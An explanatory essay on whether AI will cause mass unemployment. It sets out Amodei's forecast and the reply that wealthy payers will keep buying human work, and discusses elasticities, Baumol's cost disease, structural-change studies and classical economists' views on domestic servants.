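# Why AI may not cause mass unemployment: jobs that exist because someone with money wants to pay for them

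## What does the argument claim, and what is it an answer to?

Mass unemployment here means that a large and lasting share of the people who want paid work at going wages cannot find it. Economists have argued since the early nineteenth century about whether machines could cause this. Artificial intelligence has revived the question because it can take over tasks across nearly all office work, while a loom or a combine harvester took over one trade. Some people accept most of what the machines are expected to do, but argue that many jobs exist because somebody with money wants a person in them, whether or not production requires one. Such jobs could survive the automation of production. Economists, columnists and bloggers have all put forward versions of this argument, and they do not always have the same jobs in mind.

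### The forecast

The best-known statement of the fear comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In an interview that Axios published as *Behind the Curtain* (2025) on 28 May 2025, Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. That would be between mid-2026 and mid-2030. US unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained...* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

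Amodei's position has shifted since. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated the figure for entry-level jobs and described AI as a general substitute for human labour. In May, Lichtenberg reports, he took a milder line, saying that if a machine does 90 percent of a job, people do the remaining 10 percent and get ten times as much done. A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he saw a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" and suggested that this might be intrinsic to a technology that copies human cognition so broadly. Klein's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* quotes a more extreme forecast from Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, who expected AI to automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Klein also cites a March 2026 poll in which 70 percent of Americans expected AI to mean fewer job opportunities.

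The forecast is based on cost. According to Axios, as AI models match people at more and more tasks, business leaders will notice the savings. Firms will first stop opening new positions, then stop filling vacancies, and finally replace existing staff. If a junior paralegal costs $35 an hour and software reviews the same documents as well for $1, a firm that keeps the paralegal pays $34 more an hour for the same work.

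Amodei gives four reasons for thinking that the paralegal, after losing this job, would fail to find another. AI is improving faster than workers can retrain. It covers so many mental abilities that it puts pressure on finance, consulting and law at once, fields that a graduate might once have moved between. Within each field, it seems to match weaker performers before stronger ones, so it threatens people of a certain ability more than people in a certain trade, and ability is harder to change. And developers find the gaps in each model and train the next one to fill them, which removes the leftover tasks that used to keep people busy alongside a new machine.

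### The reply as a set of premises

A *payer* is whoever decides to spend money on a person's work, such as a household, a manager with a budget, a firm, a government or a charity.

1. A job exists when some payer values a person's work at more than the wage.
2. The payer's reason for valuing it need not be production.
3. AI makes some payers richer.
4. Some of their reasons for wanting a person survive even when a machine does the task as well.
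5. So some paid work survives.

The first premise is nearly a definition, but it leaves out the alternative. A payer who can have a machine instead will compare the two. Let *V*ₕ be what the work is worth to the payer when a person does it and *w* the wage, and let *V*ₘ and *c* be the worth and the cost of the machine's version. Where the payer must choose one or the other, the person gets the job if

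*V*ₕ − *w* > *V*ₘ − *c*, which is the same as *V*ₕ − *V*ₘ > *w* − *c*.

In the paralegal's case, the firm wants only the reviewed documents, so *V*ₕ equals *V*ₘ, the left side is zero, and the paralegal loses the job as soon as the machine is cheaper. Amodei's inference is sound in this case. But suppose a parent is choosing between a piano teacher at $40 an hour and a software tutor at $1. The teacher keeps the work if the parent values having a human in the room at more than $39 an hour, beyond what the child learns. As the machine's cost falls towards zero, this human premium has to cover the teacher's entire wage.

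The third premise matters here because income affects whether people will pay for what they prefer. A parent earning $60,000 a year may prefer the human teacher but decline to pay the extra $39, while a parent with the same preference earning $600,000 would readily pay it. Amodei would hardly dispute that AI will enrich somebody, since he suggests sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year and worries about the resulting concentration of wealth. The dispute is mostly over the fourth premise and how widely the conclusion applies.

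The argument as it stands shows only that some paid work survives, which would be true even if a few thousand butlers were the only people employed. To rule out mass unemployment, we also need to know how many people would pay for human work, how much of their new income they would spend on it, and at what wage. Amodei allows that a human touch may matter for some tasks, though he notes that many people find AI more patient than a therapist, and that his own sister, ill during a pregnancy, found Claude's bedside manner better than that of her care providers. His main doubt is whether there would be enough of these tasks to employ nearly everyone in the labour market.

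### Households and organisations

The premises leave open who the payer is, and the two usual answers lead to rather different arguments.

In the household version, people buy care, service, attention and status from other people, and buy more of them as they grow richer. The main statement of this version in 2026 is *What will be scarce?* by the economist Alex Imas. He uses "relational sector" to mean the part of the economy where human involvement is part of the product's value, and includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, personal chefs and live performers in it. His opening example is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making to save money, decided this was a mistake, and went back to hiring more baristas per store. A company's account of its own change of strategy is weak evidence for a claim about the whole economy, but it does show the kind of case Imas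 means, where a machine could make the coffee but customers were paying for more than coffee. Imas points to earlier statements of the argument by Seb Krier, Adam Ozimek and Philip Trammell. Klein says people look at today's economy and ask which tasks AI can do, and suggests they ask instead which jobs they would not want it to do.

In the organisational version of the argument, the payer is a manager or an institution that keeps staff for reasons that have little to do with output. Steve Sammartino, a professional speaker who once worked in brand management for multinational consumer-goods companies, puts this view bluntly in *Bullshit Jobs Meet Better Machines* (2026). He recalls that when his marketing budget was cut, he spent months with nothing to do on a salary of well over $100,000, and he says this happened at two of the four companies he worked for. He thinks firms keep such people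 because they can afford to and because managers want "a little empire of people under us". If the work was never necessary, a machine's ability to do it gives the firm no new reason to cut the job. This is one man's memory of a few offices more than twenty years ago, so it illustrates the view but is weak evidence for it.

The jobs Sammartino describes are *discretionary*, meaning that whoever pays for one could drop it without losing the output they live on or profit from. The anthropologist David Graeber's narrower term, *bullshit job*, covers work that even the person doing it cannot justify. A nanny's job, for example, may be discretionary but is plainly not a bullshit job.

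Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* gives a more careful reason for expecting offices to stay staffed. It accepts Imas's relational shift as part of the explanation, but focuses on the consultants, engineers and middle managers who are neither artisans nor carers. It argues that firms buy bundles of tasks rather than single tasks, so a machine that can do only some of the bundle does not yet replace the employee. This argument is about production, and it would keep people employed only while there are tasks in the bundle that machines cannot do. Amodei expects developers to close those gaps. The organisational version of the argument does not depend on them.

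Both versions depend on what payers want, which can change. The marketing writer Seth Godin agrees that many jobs rest on status, but in *Value creation, bullshit jobs and the future of work* (2026), on Seth's Blog, he predicts that bullshit jobs will disappear because executives will come to gain status from a small workforce instead of a large one. Amodei himself, however, suggests that in a very rich world companies might keep paying employees long after they have stopped providing economic value in the traditional sense. He offers this as a remedy for displacement, while Sammartino would say that firms have already been doing it for years.

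### Unemployment, wages and the labour share

People often conflate three outcomes when they argue about AI and work. *Unemployment* is the number of people who want work and cannot get it. *Wages* are what workers earn. The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers, with the rest going to the owners of capital, meaning the machines, software, buildings and data centres used in production. Any of the three can worsen while the other two hold steady or improve. An invented economy of 100 people who all want to work illustrates this.

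| | People in work | Wage | Total wages | National income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | $60,000 | $6.0m | $10m | 60% |
| Only unemployment worsens | 80 | $75,000 | $6.0m | $10m | 60% |
| Only wages worsen | 100 | $48,000 | $4.8m | $8m | 60% |
| Only the labour share worsens | 100 | $72,000 | $7.2m | $20m | 36% |

In the second row, machines have replaced twenty juniors and made the remaining eighty workers more valuable. In the third, the economy has shrunk, perhaps because imported energy has become more expensive, and workers and owners have lost the same share of their income. In the last row, the economy is booming and everybody has a job and a 20 percent pay rise, while the owners' income has more than tripled, from $4 million to $12.8 million.

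An AI boom would probably not produce the third row. If national income grows while the same number of people work, a fall in wages must also lower the labour share. The combination to worry about is therefore full employment with low pay and a small labour share. The reply does not rule this out, because its conclusion is only about whether people have paid work. Imas says the labour share may shrink, and claims only that it will not go to zero and that the relational sector can remain a substantial part of the economy. Amodei fears an "unemployed or very-low-wage" underclass. Anthropic's companion page, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, treats unemployment and low pay separately. It plans for unemployment at roughly 5 percent, at 10 percent and at unprecedented levels, and warns that governments should also watch wages, the labour share, underemployment and the number of people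 in the labour force, since people may keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse.

The argument is also limited to mass unemployment, so it could be correct even if AI caused smaller but still serious job losses. Klein thinks mass unemployment is unlikely, but suggests that a country might handle the displacement of 8 million workers worse than that of 80 million, because the larger shock would force governments to act, as the pandemic did. He compares the smaller shock to competition from China, which by the best estimates eliminated about 2 million US jobs and ruined particular towns, but prompted very little help.

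### The lump of labour

When someone predicts that machines will leave people idle, economists' standard reply is that they are committing the *lump-of-labour fallacy*. This is the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to be done, so any work a machine (or an immigrant) does is lost to everyone else. The Daily Economy's *Are the Benefits of AI Worth the Risk of 'White-Collar Bloodbath'?* quotes the economist Paul Krugman's rebuttal. American output per worker is more than four times what it was in 1952, so a quarter as many workers could now produce what the country made then, yet employment has tripled. Higher productivity raised incomes, people found new things to spend them on, and the spending created jobs.

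Critics made this charge against Amodei after his 2025 interview. David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called the AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy", as Fortune (2026) reported. But Amodei accepts that the amount of work is not fixed. He notes that 250 years ago 90 percent of Americans lived on farms, that the figure is now in the low single digits, and that the labour this released built an industrial economy. He objects that AI may also be good at the new jobs.

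Rejecting the lump of labour fallacy establishes that the total amount of work can grow, but not how much of it people will do. Suppose the work the economy wants done increases tenfold while the share done by humans falls from 100 to 5 percent. Humans then do half as much work as before (10 × 0.05 = 0.5), even though the total has grown. Pay is a separate question. By the principle of comparative advantage, people can still gain from specialising and trading with machines that are better at everything, so there may always be something worth paying a human to do. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive, small transaction costs could wipe out the gain from the trade, and that the wage may be very low even where the trade goes ahead.

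### Two elasticities

Whether new spending creates work for people depends a good deal on how buyers respond to higher incomes and lower prices. Economists measure each response with an elasticity.

*Income elasticity* is the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by one percent. Suppose a household's income rises by 10 percent, and it spends 5 percent more on groceries, because people can only eat so much, and 20 percent more on restaurants, because it can always choose a better one. The elasticity is 0.5 for groceries and 2 for restaurants. Anything with an elasticity above 1 takes a growing share of the budget as the household gets richer. The household version of the reply relies on human service having an elasticity above 1, and Imas's model is built around that idea.

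*Price elasticity* is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If a café cuts the price of a coffee by 10 percent and sells 15 percent more cups, the elasticity is 1.5. Suppose the café could afford the cut because a new machine had reduced the staff time per cup by 10 percent. Total staff time is then 0.9 × 1.15, or 1.035 times what it was, so the café needs slightly more staff time than before. If sales had risen by only 5 percent, total staff time would have fallen to 0.945 times what it was.

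The argument about payers is easy to confuse with a different reply to Amodei, which relies on price elasticity. That reply is known as the Jevons paradox, after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Klein gives a popular modern example, the first electronic spreadsheet, which in 1979 did in minutes what had taken teams of accountants days. Over the next forty years the number of accountants quadrupled, but the economy also grew a great deal, so cheaper calculation can't explain all of the increase. The paradox also gets harder to sustain as automation proceeds. When machines do 90 percent of a job, buyers must want ten times as much of the product to keep the same number of people employed; at 99 percent, they must want a hundred times as much. When machines do the whole job, higher sales create no work for people, and the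 only people still employed in it are those whom a payer wants there for some other reason.

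## How does spending by people with money become jobs for others?

In the usual account, the money to pay people who are no longer needed for production comes from automation itself, in four steps.

1. Automation makes some goods cheaper to produce, and competing sellers cut their prices.
2. Buyers have money left over after buying what they bought before, so their real incomes have risen.
3. They spend much of the extra money on things with a high income elasticity.
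4. If those things need people, employment grows there.

Suppose 1,000 households each spend $30,000 a year on machine-made goods and $20,000 on services from people. The price of the goods then halves, which leaves each household with $15,000 to spare. Each household spends $3,000 of that on more goods and $12,000 on more services. Total spending on services rises from $20 million to $32 million, and the extra $12 million pays for 300 new jobs at a wage of $40,000 a year.

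Any of these steps can fail. A monopolist may keep the saving as profit, which makes its owners richer instead of its customers, and the effect on jobs then depends on how the owners spend the money. The households may have lost their own wages to the machines, though the example assumes they haven't. They may prefer a second car to more services, or they may choose services that employ very few people, such as film streaming.

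The move off the farms, which Amodei also cites, is the standard example of these steps. Americans eat more than they did in 1900, as Imas notes, but food takes a smaller part of their budgets. They spent the rest of their money on manufactured goods and then on services, where the descendants of farm workers found jobs. Economists call this movement of spending and workers between sectors *structural change*. It depends partly on demand being *nonhomothetic*, which means that people divide their budgets differently as those budgets grow. If demand were homothetic, a household that became ten times richer would buy ten times as much bread and ten times as many haircuts.

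### Baumol's cost disease

Workers can also move between sectors when what people want stays the same. In an invented economy of 100 workers, each can make one chair or give one music lesson a day. Sixty make chairs and forty teach. A new machine then lets each chairmaker produce three chairs a day. If people still want three chairs for every two lessons, 33 workers now make about 100 chairs and the other 67 teach, because chairs need fewer workers than before. If people also come to prefer lessons as they get richer, and want one for every chair, 75 workers teach.

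A lesson used to cost the same as a chair and now costs as much as three, because a teacher who could earn the price of three chairs a day in the workshop will not teach for less. This is *Baumol's cost disease*, named after the economist William Baumol. Work whose productivity stays the same gets more expensive as productivity rises elsewhere, because its wages have to keep up. It is called a disease because schools, hospitals and orchestras become an ever larger burden on whoever pays for them. Imas, crediting Saffron Huang with the point, calls it "a feature, not a bug" for AI. The rising cost of human services is also somebody's income, and the sector that is hard to automate keeps hiring.

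The cost disease helps workers only if buyers accept the higher price. If people gave up music lessons as soon as a lesson cost as much as two chairs, the teachers would have to go back to making chairs. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which describes how readily buyers switch between two things when their relative price changes. People spend more in total on whatever has become relatively expensive when the elasticity is below 1, and less when it is above 1.

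A second difficulty is specific to AI. Baumol's teachers kept their jobs because nobody knew how to make teaching much more productive, and a machine that teaches well would remove that protection. Imas answers that some services will still stay expensive because buyers want a person to provide them and would value an automated version less. He adds that human services would grow relative to the rest of the economy even if machines advanced equally fast in every sector, as long as richer households wanted more of them. His argument therefore depends more on this income effect than on Baumol's disease, and he cites a study of structural change since the Second World War as evidence that the effect is large.

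### How much do rising incomes explain?

*Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021) examines why workers move from farms to factories to services as countries develop, and in particular how much of this movement comes from changing prices and how much from rising incomes. Many earlier models assumed that the income effect would fade as people got richer, which limited how much it could explain over the long run. The model in this paper allows the effect to persist.

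As the June 2020 draft by Comin and colleagues describes, they used postwar data on employment, prices and consumption in 39 countries, from Ghana to the United States, with an average of 42 years for each. They also used surveys of household spending in the US and India. Their main equation compares employment in a sector *i* (agriculture or services) with employment in manufacturing, *m*:

log(*L*ᵢ/*L*ₘ) = (1 − σ) log(*p*ᵢ/*p*ₘ) + (1 − σ)(εᵢ − 1) log *C* + a constant for each country and sector

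Here *L* is employment, *p* is price, *C* is an index of real consumption, σ is the elasticity of substitution, and εᵢ measures how strongly demand for sector *i* responds to income, relative to demand for manufactures. The first term on the right is the price effect and the second is the income effect. They estimated σ at 0.57 across all the countries and 0.26 among US households, both below 1, as Baumol's mechanism requires. The equation also gives an income elasticity for each sector.

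| Income elasticity | Agriculture | Manufacturing | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average US household, 1999–2010 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| Average across the 39 countries | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Tanzania, 2000 | 0.57 | 1.15 | 1.29 |
| Netherlands, 2000 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.04 |

Imas and others say that income effects explain over 75 percent of structural change, a figure from the 2019 revision of the working paper by Comin and colleagues. The 2020 draft lowers it to "over 73%", and the abstract of the published article says only that income effects account for "the bulk of" the change within countries. The 73 percent is a cautious reading of the results for services. Considered separately, income accounts for 84 percent of the predicted shift between manufacturing and services, and prices for 27 percent. The two overlap, and assigning the whole overlap to prices leaves 73 percent for income.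 Income accounts for 98 percent of the shift between agriculture and manufacturing.

These are percentages of what the model predicts, and it predicts agriculture better than services. The variance of its predictions is 97 percent of the actual variance for agriculture but only 57 percent for services, and part of that comes from fixed differences between countries. The economist Timo Boppart, using US data and a different model of demand, had concluded that prices and incomes mattered about equally. Comin and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to his assumption that buyers become less sensitive to the price of services as the economy grows, which automatically gives prices a larger role. It seems safe to say that rising incomes were a major cause of structural change, and probably the largest one, though the exact percentage depends on the model.

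A bigger problem for the argument about AI is that "services" includes more than human work. In the US survey data, it covers rent, utilities and television subscriptions as well as health care and restaurant meals. A family that gets richer and rents a larger flat buys more services but employs hardly anybody. The Dutch figure of 1.04 is also close to 1, which the income elasticity of services has to approach as they take up nearly all of a budget, because a household can't increase all its spending faster than its income. In rich countries, further growth in human work would have to come largely from households shifting their spending on services towards those that need people.

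### The labour in a rich household's shopping

Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, measured how much of people's spending goes to labour. According to the paper's 2018 draft, he used US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to trace wages through the supply chains of around four hundred goods and services. The labour in a car includes the steelworker's as well as the assembler's. He then matched these figures with household spending surveys from 1980 to 2015. Throughout the period, richer households spent a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. If people who become richer spend like people who are already rich, economic growth should raise labour's share of income.

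But the US labour share was roughly stable from the 1950s until about 1980, and then fell. Hubmer explains this by arguing that firms were also replacing workers with machines. Equipment and software got cheaper relative to consumer goods, by about 3 percent a year before 1982 and about 6 percent a year afterwards. He estimates that firms switch from labour to equipment readily enough for falling equipment prices to lower labour's share of income. The income effect roughly offset this until the early 1980s, but then equipment prices fell too fast for it to do so.

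In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about research that finds no fall in the labour share once the accounting rules are held constant. Hubmer's draft reports a consensus that the share has fallen, but acknowledges a dispute over how much. If Hubmer is right, richer people do tend to buy more labour, but this tendency was too weak to protect the labour share from forty years of cheaper equipment. AI could push the labour share down much harder. But those forty years did not end in mass unemployment. Imas told Patel that the share of prime-age Americans in work in 2026 was the highest on record apart from 2000.

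Richer households' spending also affects who gets the work. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* (Comin, Danieli and Mestieri, 2026) finds that as people get richer, they spend more in sectors that employ many high-skilled and low-skilled workers but relatively few middle-skilled ones. It estimates that this shift in spending explains 26 percent of the increase in high-skilled workers' share of hours between 1980 and 2016, and 51 percent of the increase for low-skilled workers. About a quarter of the effect came from rising income inequality. Greater inequality can therefore create jobs for some people even when the average household is no richer, though many of those jobs will be low-skilled.

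### Imas's model and its limits

Imas combines the income effect with an explanation of why people would keep wanting human services. People want some things partly because others want them and can't have them. These desires are harder to satisfy than the desire for food or chairs, because they are about setting one's household apart from others. He argues that human involvement makes a good feel exclusive in a way that AI involvement does not, and supports this with experiments on what people will pay for human-made goods. If he is right, spending on the relational sector should keep growing long after people have all the machine-made goods they could use.

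Imas also uses this argument to answer a worry he raised in an earlier essay. If AI takes most of the work, the money may go to owners who already have everything they want, while displaced workers can't afford what they want. Demand could then collapse and the economy could shrink. Imas now thinks that comparative desires act as a "release valve", because owners who have tired of buying more automated goods can still pay for other people's services. He allows that there may be a limit to this spending, since even a billionaire has only so many hours to enjoy those services.

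He is arguing only that labour's share of income will not vanish. He thinks the argument applies best to rich countries, and worries more about poor ones that depend on commodity exports. He also expects land, energy and computing power to remain scarce and to account for much of the income. His model shows how human work could keep a substantial share, but it can't be used to estimate how large, because nobody has measured what the share depends on. Imas, who now directs work on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told Patel that economists have no data on the relevant elasticities of demand. To get it, they would need to ask buyers what they would pay for a service with and without a human in each part of it.

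### How a mild preference can produce a large labour share

Philip Trammell has a simple example in which labour's share grows very large even though nobody cares much about human work. It appears in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). People consume two things, the products of capital, *K*, and the products of human labour, *L*. Their satisfaction, or utility, is

*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)).

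However much people consume, they can never get more than 10 units of utility from capital's products or more than 1 from labour's. They could live quite well without any human work. Now suppose *K* grows while *L* stays at 1, because machines can multiply but there is at most one worker per person.

We need prices to find the labour share. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to *marginal utility*, the satisfaction from one more unit. Otherwise buyers could gain by buying less of one thing and more of the other. The marginal utility of capital's products is 10e^(−*K*), and that of labour's is e^(−*L*), which stays at 0.37. Multiplying each marginal utility by its quantity gives the relative amounts people spend on the two kinds of product.

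| *K* | Marginal utility of capital's products | Spending on capital's products | Spending on labour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 2.71 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 0.37 | 99% |

When *K* doubles from 5 to 10, people have twice as much of what machines make, but one more unit is worth only 1/148 as much to them, so total spending on machine output falls to 1/74 of what it was. This is called *satiation*, when people have so much of something that more adds almost nothing. Labour is no more useful than before, and at *K* = 10 it supplies only about 6 percent of total utility. It receives 99 percent of the spending because it is the only thing people would still notice having a little more of.

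In the same formula, human work is a luxury, meaning that people spend a larger share of their budget on it as they get richer. Trammell calculates that at the prices that go with *K* = 5, a person spends nothing on human work until their budget reaches 38 percent of the average. The share spent on human work approaches five sixths as the budget grows without limit.

Trammell thinks economists tend to underrate this possibility because of how they build their models. Many treat all products as a single "output" that people can either consume or turn into more machines. In these models, labour keeps a large share of income only if it remains essential both for making machines and for making things people enjoy. Models that combine consumer goods into one total also usually assume homothetic demand, which rules out luxuries. But Trammell offers his example only as a possibility. He forecasts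 that the labour share will probably approach zero in the long run, chiefly because inventors will keep finding new things for machines to make before people tire of the old ones.

The example doesn't show much about unemployment, because it assumes that everyone works. Economic models of automation often make this assumption. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), for instance, assumes a fixed workforce and wages that adjust until everyone has a job, so displacement means that machines take over tasks, not that fewer people work. Such models can be used to estimate wages under full employment, but they aren't evidence that full employment will happen.

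### What wage would employ everyone?

In a hypothetical town, machines make all the goods. The machines' owners receive $50 million a year and spend $10 million of it on human work such as teaching, nursing and cooking. Everyone else lives by doing this work, and spends half their wages on one another's services and half on machine-made goods.

At a wage of $40,000, the owners' $10 million employs 250 people. These people spend $5 million of their wages on human work, which employs another 125, who in turn spend $2.5 million, and so on. If *W* is the total of all wages, in millions of dollars, then

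*W* = 10 + 0.5*W*, so *W* = 20.

The town therefore spends $20 million on human work and has 500 jobs.

Patel objected that in an economy like this, people who sell services to each other will also want machine-made goods, so money will keep flowing to the machine economy, and machines don't buy coffee from human baristas. Workers in this town do pay the owners $10 million a year for goods, but the owners spend the same amount on human work, so the money returns to the workers. This can continue as long as the owners keep spending a fifth of their income on human work.

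Now suppose that 990 people want work. At $40,000 a year, 490 of them have no job. Some offer to work for less, the wage falls, and each payer can afford more help for the same money. When the wage reaches about $20,200 ($20 million divided by 990), everyone has a job. The payers' demand fixes total wages at $20 million, and the number of workers determines what each one earns. Labour's share of the town's income is 29 percent ($20 million out of $70 million) whether 500 people work or 990.

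Halving workers' wages doesn't necessarily halve their standard of living. They spend half their money on human services, which have also halved in price, so they can buy as much of these as before. If machine-made goods also halve in price, workers are about as well off as they would have been at $40,000. If the price of those goods falls by 90 percent, workers are much better off. The owners get the full-time services of 495 people for the same money that used to buy 250.

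The result depends heavily on how much of their income the owners spend on human work. If they tired of machine-made goods, as people do in Trammell's example, and spent 40 percent on human work, the wage at which everyone has a job would be about $40,400. If they spent only 2 percent, that wage would be about $2,000 and labour's share would be 4 percent, which would still be consistent with Imas's claim that the share will not fall to zero.

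I have also assumed that payers spend the same amount on human work whatever it costs, which means a price elasticity of 1. If the elasticity were 0.5, halving the wage would create only about 41 percent more jobs, and the wage would have to fall to about $10,200 before all 990 people had work. The estimates by Comin and colleagues are for broad sectors, but they suggest that buyers are reluctant to switch when relative prices change. This reluctance helps workers when their services are becoming more expensive, as in Baumol's account, but hurts them when they have to accept lower wages to find work.

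People in the town can end up without jobs in two main ways. The first is that wages can't fall far enough. With a minimum wage of $30,000, the same $20 million pays for 667 jobs and leaves 323 people unemployed. Even without a legal minimum, wages may be slow to fall, and displaced workers need time to find jobs in other occupations. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models unemployment as the result of the time workers need to change occupations.

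The other is that people won't work for so little. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models a region where households spend a fixed share of their income on local services, and where each person takes a job only if the wage is high enough to make working worthwhile for them. When automation reduces the demand for labour, the wage falls and some people stop working. If nobody in our town will work for less than $25,000, the wage stops falling at that level, with 800 people in work and 190 at home. These 190 are not strictly unemployed, because they have turned down work at the going wage, but they have no earnings. In the model, people ignore any other income they have when deciding whether to work. In practice, someone with savings or a generous benefit can turn down $20,200 a year, while someone with neither will probably have to take it.

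## Did the spending of the rich employ many people in the past?

Around 1730, the Irish-born banker Richard Cantillon analysed an economy like this hypothetical town's, except that the owners had land instead of machines. He argued that landowners' tastes decide how a country uses its land, and therefore how many people it can support. Landowners receive about a third of what the land produces, and farmers and craftsmen make whatever the landowners will buy. If a landowner replaces his servants with horses, the servants and the craftsmen and labourers who supplied them have to leave the estate, and the farmers turn their cornfields into pasture. By Cantillon's figures, a carriage horse could need three or four acres, while a poor peasant could live on an acre and a half, so each new horse used land that could have fed about two people.

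Adam Smith was more interested in whether spending makes a country richer. In *Of the Accumulation of Capital, or of Productive and Unproductive Labour*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he called labour productive if it leaves behind something that can be sold. A manufacturer gets a weaver's wages back, with a profit, by selling the cloth, but a gentleman doesn't get a footman's wages back. Smith also called judges, soldiers, clergymen, doctors and opera singers unproductive, though he thought their work had value and deserved its pay. The money for unproductive labour came mostly from rent and profit, because landlords and owners of capital had the most to spare.

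Smith wanted the rich to save more and keep fewer servants. He pointed out that savings also pay wages, because somebody borrows them to hire workers. A thousand pounds spent on footmen supports them for a year, but a thousand pounds invested in a workshop comes back with a profit and can support as many workers the next year. He also thought that buying durable goods, such as houses and furniture, usually employed more people than lavish hospitality did, partly because much of the food at a great feast was thrown away.

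### Ricardo's retainers

Ricardo took the opposite view of servants in a chapter on machinery that he added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. For example, a landlord with £10,000 a year, in an economy where each worker costs £20, could buy fine furniture, which would employ 500 people to make it and no one else. If he instead took his income as food and plain clothing, about 500 people would produce them, and he could use them to support another 500 people as servants, so the same income would employ about twice as many people. Ricardo concluded that workers should want the rich to spend as much as possible on servants rather than luxuries. He thought soldiers had the same effect, and that this was why the end of a war left so many people looking for work.

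The doubling depends on 500 spare people being willing to work for little more than food and lodging. If everyone already had a job, the landlord would have to outbid other employers for servants, and the economy would have more footmen but fewer cabinetmakers.

Ricardo had earlier believed that machinery benefited all classes, but he now gave an example in which it harmed workers. A capitalist spends £13,000 a year on wages and makes £2,000 in profit. For one year, half of his workers build a machine instead of producing food and other necessities. Afterwards he has a machine worth £7,500 but only £5,500 left for wages. His profit is still £2,000, so he is no worse off, but he can employ fewer than half as many people. Ricardo thought the others might eventually find work again, because cheaper goods would let the capitalist save and invest more, and because richer owners would want more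 servants.

He also opposed discouraging machinery, because owners might take their capital abroad. Machinery at home would at least employ some people, he reasoned, since it "cannot be worked without the assistance of men". Smith's case for saving similarly assumes that people who invest their savings have to hire workers. If AI could build and run other machines without help, an owner who reinvested everything might employ nobody, though spending some of that money on a cook would still create a job.

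### Can the rich save too much?

In *Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1820, Malthus worried that the rich would spend too little. He thought merchants and manufacturers mostly wanted to build up a fortune and, working seven or eight hours a day in a counting-house, had little time to enjoy spending it. Their workers would have liked to buy more but couldn't afford to. Landlords spent freely, but not enough to make up the difference. If the capitalists invested their savings in making more goods, they would have trouble selling them, and both capital and workers could be idle for years. Ricardo held that the demand for labour grows as people save and invest, though more slowly than capital.

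Malthus answered that a productive country needs many people who consume goods without making any, such as servants, lawyers, doctors and soldiers. He added that servants lead their employers to buy more, since nobody with more than £500 a year would want such a large house if they had to sweep it themselves. But he thought a country with too many servants would produce too few goods, and he admitted that economists could not work out the best proportion. He was also warier of unproductive workers paid out of taxes than of those whom people chose to employ.

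Malthus's argument is more relevant to AI than Smith's if machines can make far more than their owners want to buy. Imas's "release valve" is much the same idea, except that it relies on the desire for status.

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), Thorstein Veblen explained domestic service mainly by status. He argued that a footman who does almost nothing is useful to his master because everyone can see that the master can afford to waste a grown man's time. Training matters for the same reason, since a butler who serves dinner like a ploughman suggests that his employer couldn't pay for a better one. Veblen thought household devices were already so good that, apart from nurses for the infirm, hardly anyone would keep servants except to maintain their reputation.

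If Veblen was right, a machine that does the housework would not by itself eliminate servants. But he also explained why people might display their wealth through goods instead. Neighbours in a village know how many servants a family keeps, but strangers in a city's theatres, hotels and parks can judge a family only by what they see, so clothes and other goods advertise its wealth better. He observed that gentlemen were tending to have fewer dependants each. Even if the desire for status is insatiable, it may therefore not always create jobs.

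### How many servants were there?

Domestic service was one of the largest employers in Victorian and Edwardian Britain. *Female relatives and domestic service in nineteenth-century England and Wales* (You, 2023) reports that nearly 9 percent of adult women worked in it in 1851. The paper's revised figures also count women who kept house for relatives, and by that count service probably employed more women than all manufacturing combined. Many of these relatives did real work, but they are weaker evidence that spending creates jobs, because family obligation may have mattered more than anyone's spending.

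*The Demand for Residential Domestic Service in the London of 1901* (Outram, 2017) reports that in 1901 just under 1.7 million of the 4.2 million working women and girls in England and Wales were domestic and other servants. With another 124,000 men and boys, the industry employed roughly one worker in eight and was larger than agriculture, coal mining or textiles. These figures include charwomen and laundry workers, but female indoor servants alone numbered 1.33 million, nearly a third of all women in work. According to the *General Report* of the 1911 census, 27 percent of unmarried women in their early twenties were indoor servants.

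Vision of Britain's *Occupations and Industries*, a chapter of the 1911 census report, records that the number of servants was still growing, but more slowly than the number of families.

| Female indoor servants in England and Wales | 1881 | 1901 | 1911 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,230,406 | 1,330,783 | 1,359,359 |
| Per 1,000 families | 218 | 189 | 170 |
| Per 1,000 people | 47 | 41 | 38 |

Few servants worked in great houses. Outram describes the typical employer as an urban middle-class household with one, two or three servants. Outram studied 492 middle-class households by matching civil servants' salaries with their census returns. These households averaged just under one live-in servant, and those with more than £1,000 a year averaged nearly four. According to another historian whom Outram cites, Lancaster families who employed servants often had much the same social standing as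 the servants' own families.

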